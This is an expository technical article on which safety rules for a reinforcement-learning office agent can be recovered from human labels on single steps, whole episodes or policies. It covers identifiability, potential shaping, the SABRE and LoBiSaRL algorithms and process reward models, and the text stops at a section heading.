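# Which safety properties can be identified from step, trajectory or policy-level human labels

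## Labels, safety properties and what it means to identify one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. For many tasks nobody can specify that reward in advance, so developers collect human judgements of the agent's behaviour and fit a reward to them, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These judgements can also teach an agent what it must not do. A person may judge a single action, a whole episode, or the agent's record over many episodes, and this choice partly determines which safety rules a learning algorithm can recover.

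A rule is not identifiable if a different rule would lead people to give exactly the same labels, because no number of labels can then separate the two. A rule can also be identifiable but require more labels than anyone can pay for. The problem is then its sample complexity, the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

### The agent, its reward and its costs

Consider an office agent that reads files, asks its user for confirmation, sends mail and deletes things. Researchers usually describe an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines as follows. At each moment the environment is in a state $s$: which files are open, what is in the mailbox, what the user has answered. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$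 and $a$, not on anything earlier. A state together with the action the agent takes in it is a step. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of steps in one episode, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Its return is the total reward along the way,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, it assigns a probability to each action. The policy and the environment together fix how likely every trajectory is.

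*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the constrained MDP, which represents harm separately from reward. Each step has a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to harm, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect some limit on cost. If harm were only negative reward, an agent could make up for deleting a backup by finishing enough other tasks.

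### Three units of judgement

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts human feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension is how much behaviour a judgement covers, from a single state and action, through segments and episodes, to the agent's entire behaviour. The main units on that scale are the step, the trajectory and the policy.

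A step label is a judgement on one action, such as "deleting that folder was wrong". A trajectory label is a judgement on a whole episode, given as a yes or no, a comparison with another episode, or a grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), for example, has people give each episode one of several ordered scores, on the grounds that these are easy to give and carry more information than a yes or no. The literature calls training on step labels process supervision and training on trajectory labels outcome supervision.

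A policy label is a judgement of behaviour across many episodes. An auditor who reviews a month of the office agent's logs and decides that its error rate is acceptable gives one policy label, even if they read thousands of episodes. The auditor may also have judged each episode, but if the learning algorithm receives only the final verdict, it has only a policy label.

### Five kinds of safety rule

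The office agent has five rules, and each stands for a different kind of safety property.

| Kind of property | The office agent's rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden step | Never delete a backup | $c(s_t,a_t)=0$ at every step, where $c=1$ for deleting a backup |
| Rule about history | Never send outside after reading a confidential file unless the user has confirmed | No beginning of the episode contains the forbidden sequence |
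| Budget per episode | At most ten outside mails per episode | $\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\le 10$ in every episode, where $c=1$ for an outside mail |
| Limit on a rate | A wrongful send in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes | $P_\pi(\text{episode contains a wrongful send}) < 1/10{,}000$ |
| Relational property | What the agent sends must not depend on a secret | $P_\pi(\text{mail} \mid \text{secret}=x)$ is the same for every $x$ |

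Anyone who can see the state and the action can check the backup rule. Checking the confirmation rule also requires knowing what the agent read earlier in the episode, because that determines whether the same outside mail is harmless or a violation.

Computer scientists have a precise term for rules that some finite beginning of a run can already break. They call them safety properties, which is narrower than the everyday sense of "safety". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property $P$ as a set of permitted executions and call it a safety property when every execution $\sigma$ outside the set has gone irreparably wrong by some identifiable point:

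$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the execution up to point $i$ and $\beta$ is any continuation. Lamport (2024) states the same idea more plainly in *Liveness*: if an execution violates the property, a finite portion of it is enough to show the violation.

A liveness property, by contrast, requires something good to happen eventually, such as the agent answering every request. However long a request has waited, the agent may still answer it, so no finite beginning of an execution violates the property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses availability as an example: "nobody waits forever"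 is not a safety property, but it becomes one if the wait is limited to a fixed maximum. The office agent's episodes are finite, so the end of an episode can act as the deadline.

The backup rule and the mail limit are also safety properties in this formal sense. For the mail limit, the irreparable event is the eleventh outside mail, because nothing the agent does afterwards can lower the count. This requires that costs are never negative. If deleting a draft reduced the count by one, an episode could exceed the limit and then recover.

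The confirmation rule differs from the others because it requires memory, though very little. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) describes automata that read an execution one state at a time and reject it as soon as they have no permitted move. Schneider draws such an automaton for the policy "no Send after FileRead", with one state for before the first file read and one for after. The office agent's version also needs one bit, which switches on when the agent reads a confidential file and off when the user confirms. If the state $s$ includes that bit, the rule about history becomes a rule about single steps, which forbids sending outside while the bit is on. Otherwise, the rule is not a function of state and action, and a step label based only on those two cannot express it.

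A hard budget must hold in every episode (strictly, with probability 1), while an expected budget only has to hold on average over the policy's episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference in an environment with two actions. Going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right ends the episode. Under a hard limit of five units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy that the paper gives goes left each time with probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c=5$ that probability is $5/6$, so about a third of episodes exceed five units of damage, since $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$. Likewise, an office agent that averages ten outside emails per episode could send thirty in one episode.

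The error-rate rule applies to the policy, so no single episode can break it, even one with a wrongful send (an outside mail that should not have gone out). Wachi and colleagues list this form as the joint chance constraint, a cap on the probability that an episode contains any violation. This constraint is hard to optimise directly, so some methods instead cap the expected number of violations per episode, which is stricter because that number is always at least as large as the probability. If an agent's rare bad episodes contain fifty wrongful sends each, the expected number is fifty times the probability that the rule limits.

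The secrecy rule is also a property of a set of episodes rather than of any single one, but for a different reason. Suppose the office agent knows of an unannounced merger and sends an ordinary email proposing Tuesday for a meeting. The email leaks the secret only if the agent would have proposed another day had there been no merger, and checking that requires comparing runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory of such rules. Its standard example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance make no difference to what users with low clearance observe. A hyperproperty is any property of the whole set of a system's executions, so the term also covers averages over all runs. Averages and the secrecy rule still need separate treatment in labeling. People can estimate an error rate by judging episodes one at a time and counting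 the errors, but this may reveal nothing about secrecy, because every episode can look fine.

### When unlimited labels fix a rule

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines what labels can and cannot determine. It models a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns the data that people would produce, in unlimited quantity, if $R$ were the true one. For noiseless comparisons between trajectories, $f(R)$ is the complete ranking of trajectories by return. A learning algorithm observes $f(R^*)$ for the true reward $R^*$, and can at best find some reward $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$. All such rewards fit the data equally well, and together they are the ambiguity of the data source.

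Ambiguity may do no harm. Let $g$ be the purpose of the exercise, written as another function of the reward, for example the function that returns the best policy. The labels are good enough for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. Nothing here depends on $R$ being a reward. It can be a cost, or any hypothesis about what a safety rule forbids, with $g$ as the verdict on a given step, episode or policy. A rule is identifiable from a kind of label when every hypothesis that fits unlimited labels of that kind gives the same verdict.

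A small case shows how this can fail. The office agent can leave a payroll file alone, or open it and then either mail a summary or close it. Two hypotheses about cost are:

- A: opening costs 1; mailing, closing and leaving the file alone cost 0.
- B: mailing costs 1 and closing costs 1; opening and leaving the file alone cost 0.

Suppose people label whole episodes and always give the correct total cost. Under both hypotheses, an episode totals 1 if the agent opens the file and 0 if it does not, so $f(A) = f(B)$ and more labels of this kind cannot distinguish A from B. This is harmless for someone who wants the policy with the lowest expected cost, because both hypotheses favour leaving the file alone. But a monitor that blocks costly steps would act differently under each hypothesis. Under A it would stop the agent from opening the payroll file, while under B it would let the agent open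 the file and then block both ways out. One correct step label on opening the file would show which hypothesis is right.

The same definition gives a way to compare data sources. Skalse and colleagues call $f$ no more ambiguous than another source $h$ if any two rewards that $f$ fails to separate are also not separated by $h$. Anything an algorithm computes from a set of labels is therefore at least as ambiguous as the labels. A larger reward model may choose differently among A, B and the other rewards that fit the labels equally well, but its choice will reflect the model's inductive biases rather than evidence in the data. Exact step costs add up to exact episode totals, so they are never more ambiguous than the totals, and the payroll file shows that they can be strictly less ambiguous. If each of two sources separates rewards that the other cannot, collecting both leaves less ambiguity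 than either does alone. Discouragingly, the paper adds that most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within one fixed environment.

All of this assumes that $f$ correctly describes how people label. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat errors in that description as a separate problem from ambiguity. They study algorithms that infer a reward from a person's behaviour, and doubt that any realistic model of the person will be free of such errors. If $f$ is wrong, an algorithm can converge on a reward outside the true ambiguity set.

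### Potential shaping

The step from A to B is an instance of potential shaping, which moves reward or cost between earlier and later steps so that comparisons between complete episodes do not change. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with $\Phi = 0$ for states that end the episode. Then replace the cost by

$$c'(s,a,s') = c(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. (In this formula the cost of a step may depend on where the step leads.) Over a full episode of $T$ steps the extra terms cancel in pairs, because each state along the way has its potential added once, on arrival, and subtracted once, on departure:

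$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The remaining term depends only on the starting state. If $\Phi$ is zero there, episode totals don't change. If $\Phi$ has the same nonzero value in every starting state, all totals shift by the same amount, so every comparison between them stays the same.

For the payroll file, let $\gamma = 1$, and let $\Phi = -1$ in the state where the file is open and $\Phi = 0$ in every other state. Opening the file then costs $1 - 1 = 0$, while mailing and closing it each cost $0 + 1 = 1$, which are the costs under hypothesis B. All costs are between 0 and 1 under both hypotheses, so requiring nonnegative costs narrows the choice of $\Phi$ but rules out neither hypothesis.

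Engineers often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but badly chosen ones teach the agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based reward shaping to avoid this problem. The paper proves that adding rewards of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also proves that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. The same theorem implies that when we try to infer individual costs from behaviour or episode totals, a large family of wrong answers will also fit.

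Recent theory has not shrunk the family. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to very general state and action spaces. For a fixed environment, it proves, the behaviour of an agent that acts optimally with some deliberate randomness fixes the reward only up to potential shaping and up to arbitrary changes on steps that the agent never takes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the question to a long line of work in economics, writes the set of equivalent rewards as

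$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s),$$

with $\beta$ for the discount factor and $h$ for the potential. The environment's transition probabilities $p$ appear in this version, so two rewards that are interchangeable in one environment can come apart in another. That helps an observer who can watch the same agent in two sufficiently different environments: the paper cites a proof that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant. It hurts a developer who learns a reward in a test office and relies on it in a real one, where mail bounces and users reply at different rates. There the learned reward may no longer be equivalent to the true one.

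### How many labels it takes

Skalse and colleagues describe what people could learn from infinite data, not from a data set of a given size. A property that infinite data would identify can still take many labels to check. If trajectory labels record whether each episode contains a wrongful send, an unlimited number of them determines the office agent's error rate exactly, so the error-rate rule is identifiable from them. But suppose reviewers want 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row would be $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches about 30,000. The reviewers must therefore read about 30,000 episodes without finding a wrongful send. An agent with half the allowed error rate, 1 in 20,000, would pass that test only about 22% of the time.

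The backup rule is difficult for a different reason. One correct label is enough to show that deleting a backup is forbidden, but a reviewer has to come across a deletion first. If the agent deletes a backup once in a million steps, reviewers who label steps at random will need about a million labels, on average, to see one deletion. Coverage means how well the labelled data include the steps that the trained policy will take. Training changes the policy, so an agent can start deleting backups after labelling has ended, even if no reviewer ever saw it delete one.

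## What labels on single steps recover

To give a step label, a person marks one action of the office agent in one state as safe or unsafe. Correct labels on every state-action pair would give developers the complete list of forbidden steps, so a rule like "never delete a backup" is identifiable from step labels. But the labels alone give no information about unlabeled pairs.

To judge steps that nobody has labeled, a learner needs a hypothesis class, meaning a limited set of candidate rules. Suppose the candidates are all rules of the form "never send an attachment larger than $k$ megabytes". If a 2 MB attachment is labeled safe and a 20 MB one unsafe, the learner can infer that anything smaller than 2 MB is safe and anything larger than 20 MB is unsafe. A label at 11 MB would roughly halve the undecided range. This only works if the true rule is among the candidates. If the true rule depends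 on who receives the attachment, the learner will draw wrong conclusions even when every label is correct.

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, call the unsettled part the region of disagreement. Let $V(D)$ be the candidate rules that fit all the labelled data $D$, where a rule $f$ assigns "safe" or "unsafe" to each pair. For an action $a$, the region is

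$$RD^a(D) = \{s : f(s,a) \neq f'(s,a) \text{ for some } f, f' \in V(D)\}.$$

Yes-or-no labels can leave a large region undetermined between the points labelled safe and those labelled unsafe. If people gave numerical safety scores instead, even noisy ones, a learner that knows the scores follow a straight line could fit the line and estimate where it crosses zero.

### How SABRE decides what to ask

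Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, SABRE, is designed for an agent that must not take unsafe actions even while it is learning. A person answers questions between episodes, and only about states the agent has already visited. The procedure is:

1. Find the policies that are safe under every candidate rule still standing. This set always includes a fallback policy that developers know to be safe in advance.
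2. Give the agent an artificial reward for being in a state where the remaining rules disagree about some action. Train it to collect as much of this reward as it can, using only policies from step 1.
3. Run the trained policy for a batch of episodes. For each state it visited, ask the person about every action on which the rules disagree, and drop the rules that the answers contradict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then return to step 1 with the new labels.
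5. After $H$ rounds, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, train the agent on its real task, again using only policies that all remaining rules permit.

The agent never has to try a possibly unsafe action to learn whether it is safe. For example, it can enter a folder where deletion might be forbidden, do something else there, and have the person label the deletion afterwards. The agent needs the $H$ rounds because each one adds about one step to the part of the episode in which the safety of every safe policy's actions is known.

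Let $U(D)$ be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of reaching a state with disagreement during an episode. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the best policy that SABRE has established to be safe falls short of the best truly safe policy by at most $H\,U(D)$. SABRE explores to reduce $U(D)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best safe one. The safety guarantee is stronger because, under the assumptions, it is certain that neither the final policy nor any policy used in training ever takes an unsafe action.

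Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most

$$A\,H^2 \log(1/\epsilon)\,\log(1/\delta)\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The other factors measure how many policies it takes to cover the states that safe policies visit ($d_\Pi$), how slowly the region of disagreement shrinks ($d_\theta$), and how rich the class of rules is ($d_{VC}$). The bound on episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore at least doubles the bound on episodes but adds only a fixed amount to the bound on labels.

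These guarantees hold only if the class contains the true rule, developers know a safe fallback, and the underlying learning algorithm can get close to the optimum for any reward. For the office agent, the fallback could be to stop and hand over to a person. Bennett and colleagues call the reliance on a correct class and a known fallback a major limitation. SABRE also treats every label as correct, so one wrong label can eliminate the true rule.

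SABRE was tested in a small artificial environment with four actions and five steps per episode. The agent could take a high-reward path where it learned about safety slowly or a low-reward path where it learned quickly. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, reached a near-optimal return, and requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The experiment was designed to satisfy the safety assumptions, so it mainly confirms the theory.

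SABRE does not recover the whole safety rule, because it leaves states unlabelled if the agent can reach them only through an unsafe action. This is harmless as long as the agent follows the rule, but if a fault or another user puts it in such a state, the labels may be no guide to what is safe there.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler related method that asks people after each episode about only the state-action pairs on which the agent is most uncertain. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still requires safety during training, but limits accumulated cost instead of forbidding individual steps. Its method learns about reward and cost only from binary human judgements, yet the leading terms in its bound on the number of trajectories match those for methods that observe both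 directly.

### LoBiSaRL and the rest of the episode

An action can be safe now and still leave the agent with no safe action a moment later. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the example of a racing driver travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall. SABRE excludes such dead ends by assuming a fallback that is always safe. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, does without that assumption and requires at every time $t$ that

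$$P\big(\text{every step from } t \text{ to the end of the episode is safe}\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Requiring a whole episode to be safe with a given probability is stricter than requiring each step to be safe with that probability. If each of 50 steps is independently safe with probability 0.999, the whole episode is safe only about 95% of the time.

LoBiSaRL gives each state-action pair a safety score, a weighted sum of known features, and learns the weights from safe and unsafe labels. A higher score means a higher chance that the step is safe. The algorithm then takes a pessimistic estimate of the current score, $\ell(s_t,a_t)$, and subtracts the most that the score could fall before the episode ends:

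$$\ell(s_t,a_t) - F_t \ge z.$$

Here $z$ is the required score. The possible fall $F_t$ grows with the number of steps left and with how far the agent plans to depart from a known cautious policy, such as driving at a low constant speed. The bound on $F_t$ rests on the assumptions that similar pairs have similar features and that the state moves only a limited distance per step under the cautious policy.

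In tests on 100 random grid worlds, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions, while a version that checked only the current step averaged 3.3. LoBiSaRL earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety, compared with 86% for the version that looked one step ahead. The safety rules in these worlds followed the kind of model LoBiSaRL assumes, so the tests don't measure how it performs when that model is wrong. The assumption of small movements also fits a car better than an office agent, which can turn a draft into a sent email with one click.

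SABRE and LoBiSaRL learn the same kind of rule, because under LoBiSaRL's definition an episode is safe exactly when every step in it is safe. Unlike SABRE, LoBiSaRL tolerates noisy labels, guarantees safety only with high probability, and receives a label on every step it takes instead of choosing which labels to request.

### When the rule depends on the past

The confirmation rule becomes a step rule once the state includes a bit recording whether the agent has read a confidential file without getting confirmation. Both the labeller and the learner need to see that bit. Suppose the agent sends an external email in each of 1,000 episodes, and in 100 of them it had already read a confidential file without getting confirmation. A labeller who sees the full log marks those 100 sends unsafe and the other 900 safe.

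If the learner also receives the bit, it can separate the safe sends from the unsafe ones perfectly, and two labels would have been enough. Without the bit, it receives only the current action, which is unsafe 10% of the time. More labels make that 10% estimate more precise but don't show which sends are unsafe. SABRE would fail entirely, because no rule over the visible pairs can fit both a safe and an unsafe label on the same pair.

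Showing the bit to the learner but not the labeller doesn't help either. A labeller who sees only "send outside mail" has to mark every such send the same way or guess, so the labels carry no information about the past.

Developers cannot always add such a bit, because real data may not include auxiliary states of this kind, as Skalse and colleagues warn. For language models, the state can be the whole text so far. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) note in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the last state then contains the entire trajectory. This makes the history available but reduces the labels' coverage. Unlike a single well-chosen bit, which recurs constantly, a long log almost never occurs twice, so a label on one log helps with another only if the learner works out which parts matter.

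### Budgets and rates have to be counted

Under the limit of ten outside mails per episode, someone who judges each mail on its own will mark the eleventh safe because it looks just like the tenth. Step labels can still support the rule if people instead label whether each step sends an outside mail and a program counts those that do, but the number ten must then come from another source. Alternatively, the state can include a count of outside mails sent, which turns the limit into a ban on a single step, sending an outside mail when the count is already ten.

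The limit on the error rate applies across episodes, so a counter inside one episode does not help with it. Step labels can show which sends are wrongful, but how often wrongful sends happen depends on the policy. Estimating the rate therefore requires a random sample of the agent's own episodes. The labels SABRE collects would give a misleading estimate, because SABRE is designed to select doubtful cases.

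Developers could instead train a classifier on the step labels and run it over every log. But for rare errors, the classifier must be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one clean episode in 1,000, the measured error rate will be about ten times the permitted 1 in 10,000, even for an agent that makes no errors.

### Three meanings of "bad step"

So far a label has meant that the step itself is forbidden. People who call a step bad may mean something else, and the differences can be written down exactly. Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of the step. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of these Q-values over the actions that $\pi$ might choose, and the advantage is the difference:

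$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

A person may therefore mean that the step is harmful in itself (positive cost), that things are likely to end badly after it (high Q-value), or that it is worse than what the agent usually does (positive advantage, since advantage is measured in cost here).

Suppose a user asks the office agent to email some documents to an outside accountant. The agent prepares the email in the current step and sends it in the next, when a leak would cause 1 unit of harm. To prepare it, the agent can open and check every file, or it can skip the check and attach either the latest file or the whole folder. Opening every file causes 0.2 units of harm because it exposes confidential material unnecessarily. The agent currently attaches the whole folder 80% of the time and takes each of the other two options 10% of the time, so its expected harm is $V = 0.1(0.3) + 0.1(0.6)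 + 0.8(0.9) = 0.81$.

| Action | Cost now | Chance of a later leak | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and check every file | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.51 |
| Attach latest file unchecked | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.21 |
| Attach whole folder unchecked | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.09 |

A labeler who judges by cost objects only to checking the files. One who objects to Q-values above 0.5 rejects both unchecked options, and one who judges by advantage rejects only attaching the whole folder. If training then changes the agent so that it checks the files 80% of the time and picks each of the other options 10% of the time, $V$ falls to 0.39. Attaching the latest file goes from better than usual (an advantage of −0.21) to worse than usual (+0.21), although neither the action nor its consequences have changed.

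Some early methods use the cost reading. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes algorithms that treat feedback as an instantaneous rating of the current decision, and reports that one of them performed worse when people's feedback became inconsistent.

There is good evidence that people shift their standard as the agent changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain cells. In the last episode, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants who had earlier watched the dog walk through the forbidden cells gave the first step of this route an average of 9.8. Those who had earlier seen the roundabout route gave it −18.3, and those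 who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. This fits the advantage reading, though people may be less flexible about flat prohibitions than about efficiency.

The Q-value reading is common in work on mathematical reasoning, where developers train process reward models to score the steps of a solution. To avoid paying annotators, they have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and record how often the final answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared these labels with human judgements of whether each step was correct. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, a model trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5 (average F1), and one trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples scored 40.1. When the task was to choose the best of eight complete answers,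 the model trained on automatic labels did slightly better, at 65.9% against 64.9%. Stopping a particular harmful action, as a monitor has to do, is closer to finding the first wrong step than to choosing the best answer.

Labels of this kind also depend on which policy finishes the episode. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that a wrong step can look correct if the model later fixes its own mistake. Labels based on a single episode also depend on chance. In an example from *AdaStep* (2026), an existing training method gave the same correct cleaning action an advantage of 4.13 in a successful run and −0.74 in each of three others, only because of what happened later. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one remedy, a model that separately predicts whether a step is correct and how likely it is to lead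 to success. This did better than predicting the likelihood of success alone.

Once a solution contains an error, it becomes unclear whether later steps are wrong in themselves. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore labels only the position of the first error. That convention suits proofs better than safety. An agent that deletes two backups has done harm twice, but labels that stop at the first deletion can't be used to count the harms.

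### Which judgements can serve as step rewards

Developers often feed step judgements straight into training as rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that this works for advantages and can fail for Q-values. (They also study learning from episode totals.) Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. For any fixed policy $\mu$, the advantages of $\mu$ collected along the way by another policy $\pi$ add up, in expectation, to

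$$J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy that collects the most advantage also collects the most true reward, even if $\mu$ is a bad policy. Using the advantage as a reward is another case of potential shaping, with $V^\mu$ as the potential, because without discounting $A^\mu(s,a)$ is the reward plus the expected $V^\mu$ of the next state minus $V^\mu$ of the current one.

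For Q-values they give a two-step counterexample. The agent first moves to room B or room C, earning nothing. In B it can earn 1 or 0, and in C it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go to B and earn 1. Let $\mu$ be a policy that goes to B but makes the worse choice in either room. Under $\mu$, moving to B has a Q-value of 0 and moving to C has a Q-value of 1/2.

| Route, with the better choice in the room | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
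|---|---|---|---|
| Room B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on Q-values goes to C and loses 1/3. The Q-value of the first move already includes the reward $\mu$ would earn in the room, and training then adds the reward from the room again.

Advantages do have a weakness for safety work, which is that they do not fix the costs of individual steps. Skalse and colleagues show that they leave potential shaping undetermined. In the payroll example, the cost falls either on opening the file or on whatever the agent does next. If the agent opens the file with probability $p$, opening has advantage $1-p$ under both hypotheses, and mailing and closing have advantage 0 under both. Exact Q-values do separate them, because mailing has Q-value 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. When cost depends only on state and action,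 a learner that knows the policy and the environment can recover every cost from the Q-values by subtraction:

$$c(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. So Q-values hold more information about forbidden steps, provided that nobody uses them as step costs without this correction.

The advantages of a cost also add up only to the difference between two policies' expected costs, so checking a policy against an expected budget of ten mails requires a separate estimate of how many the baseline policy $\mu$ sends. The theorem also requires all the advantages to come from one policy. If people judge each step against the agent's current behavior, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, labels pooled over a long training run mix many baselines. Their algorithm, COACH, avoids this by applying each label to the policy at about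 the time the person gives it.

### Comparing a step with nothing

People can also compare pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider fragments of any length, from a full run down to a single step or an empty fragment with no steps. They prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the exact reward of every possible transition (a state, an action and the next state), which removes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

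The proof needs only the comparison between one transition and the empty fragment at its starting state. It assumes Boltzmann noise: a person prefers fragment $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)} + e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}},$$

where $G$ is the fragment's return and $\beta$ says how reliably people pick the better one. The empty fragment has return 0. If people prefer the transition to nothing with probability $p$, its reward must be

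$$R = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and cost counted as negative reward, people would choose opening the payroll file over doing nothing about 27% of the time if opening it has a cost of 1, and 50% if it has a cost of 0. Enough comparisons therefore distinguish the two cases, which episode totals could not do.

The result depends on the exact form of the noise, on knowing $\beta$, and on unlimited comparisons of every possible transition. If $\beta$ is unknown, the rewards are determined only up to a positive factor. Perfectly reliable labellers would reveal less. Their choices would show whether a step is better or worse than nothing, which is enough for a forbidden-step rule, but in some environments they would show only the order of the rewards. The result also requires labellers to judge the fragment alone. Someone who dislikes opening the file because of what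 the agent might do next is judging something closer to a Q-value than to a reward.

Severe harms are the hardest to measure this way, because people almost never choose them by mistake. At $\beta = 1$, they would choose a step with cost 10 over no action in about 1 in 22,000 comparisons, and a step with cost 12 in about 1 in 163,000. A few labels would be enough to tell that both are bad, but telling them apart would take tens of thousands of labels.

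## Trajectory labels when harm adds up

Labelling every step of a fifty-step episode takes fifty judgements. Reviewers can instead read the whole log and give a single judgement, either the total harm the episode did or which of two episodes did more. If harm adds up, an episode $\tau$ has total cost

$$c(\tau) = \sum_t c(s_t, a_t).$$

The limit of ten outside mails applies to the total across steps, so a correct total shows whether an episode stayed within it. Totals often don't show which steps did the harm, but with good coverage they predict fairly well how much harm a new policy will do.

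### What totals and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues prove that if reviewers report the exact total cost of every episode the agent could produce, these totals determine the cost function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state. The other is any change to the costs of transitions the agent cannot reach, because those costs never enter a total. If an administrator later gives the office agent access to a new server, the learned costs of everything on that server will be guesses.

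Neither change affects the total of any episode the agent can produce. All cost functions that fit the labels therefore give the same expected cost for any given policy, so both the hard budget and the expected budget are identifiable from totals. A list of forbidden steps is generally not identifiable, because shaping can move cost from one step to another.

Comparisons between complete episodes reveal slightly less. Under Boltzmann noise, the frequency of people's mistakes again shows the size of the difference, here between two totals. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind leave the potential free to take any value $k$ in the starting states, provided it is the same value in all of them. Every total can then shift by the same amount. (Noiseless comparisons leave more open.)

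That shift doesn't change which of two policies looks less harmful, but it can change whether a policy appears to stay within a harm budget. Comparisons can show that one episode contained three more outside emails than another without showing whether the counts were 9 and 12 or 6 and 9. Adding one episode with a known total, such as one in which the agent sent nothing, determines the actual counts.

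Totals also have an advantage over Q-values when the environment changes. Suppose an email to a mistyped address bounces half the time and otherwise reaches a stranger. If each delivery does 1 unit of harm, the Q-value of sending the email is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if every attempt does 0.5 units of harm, delivered or not. If the bounce rate then falls to 10%, the expected harm rises to 0.9 in the first case but stays at 0.5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when cost can depend on where a step leads, a cost function learned from Q-values can be almost arbitrary in an environment with different transition probabilities. Episode totals distinguish the two cases, because they are 0 for bounced emails and 1 for delivered ones in the first case, and always 0.5 in the second.

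### Finding the costly step

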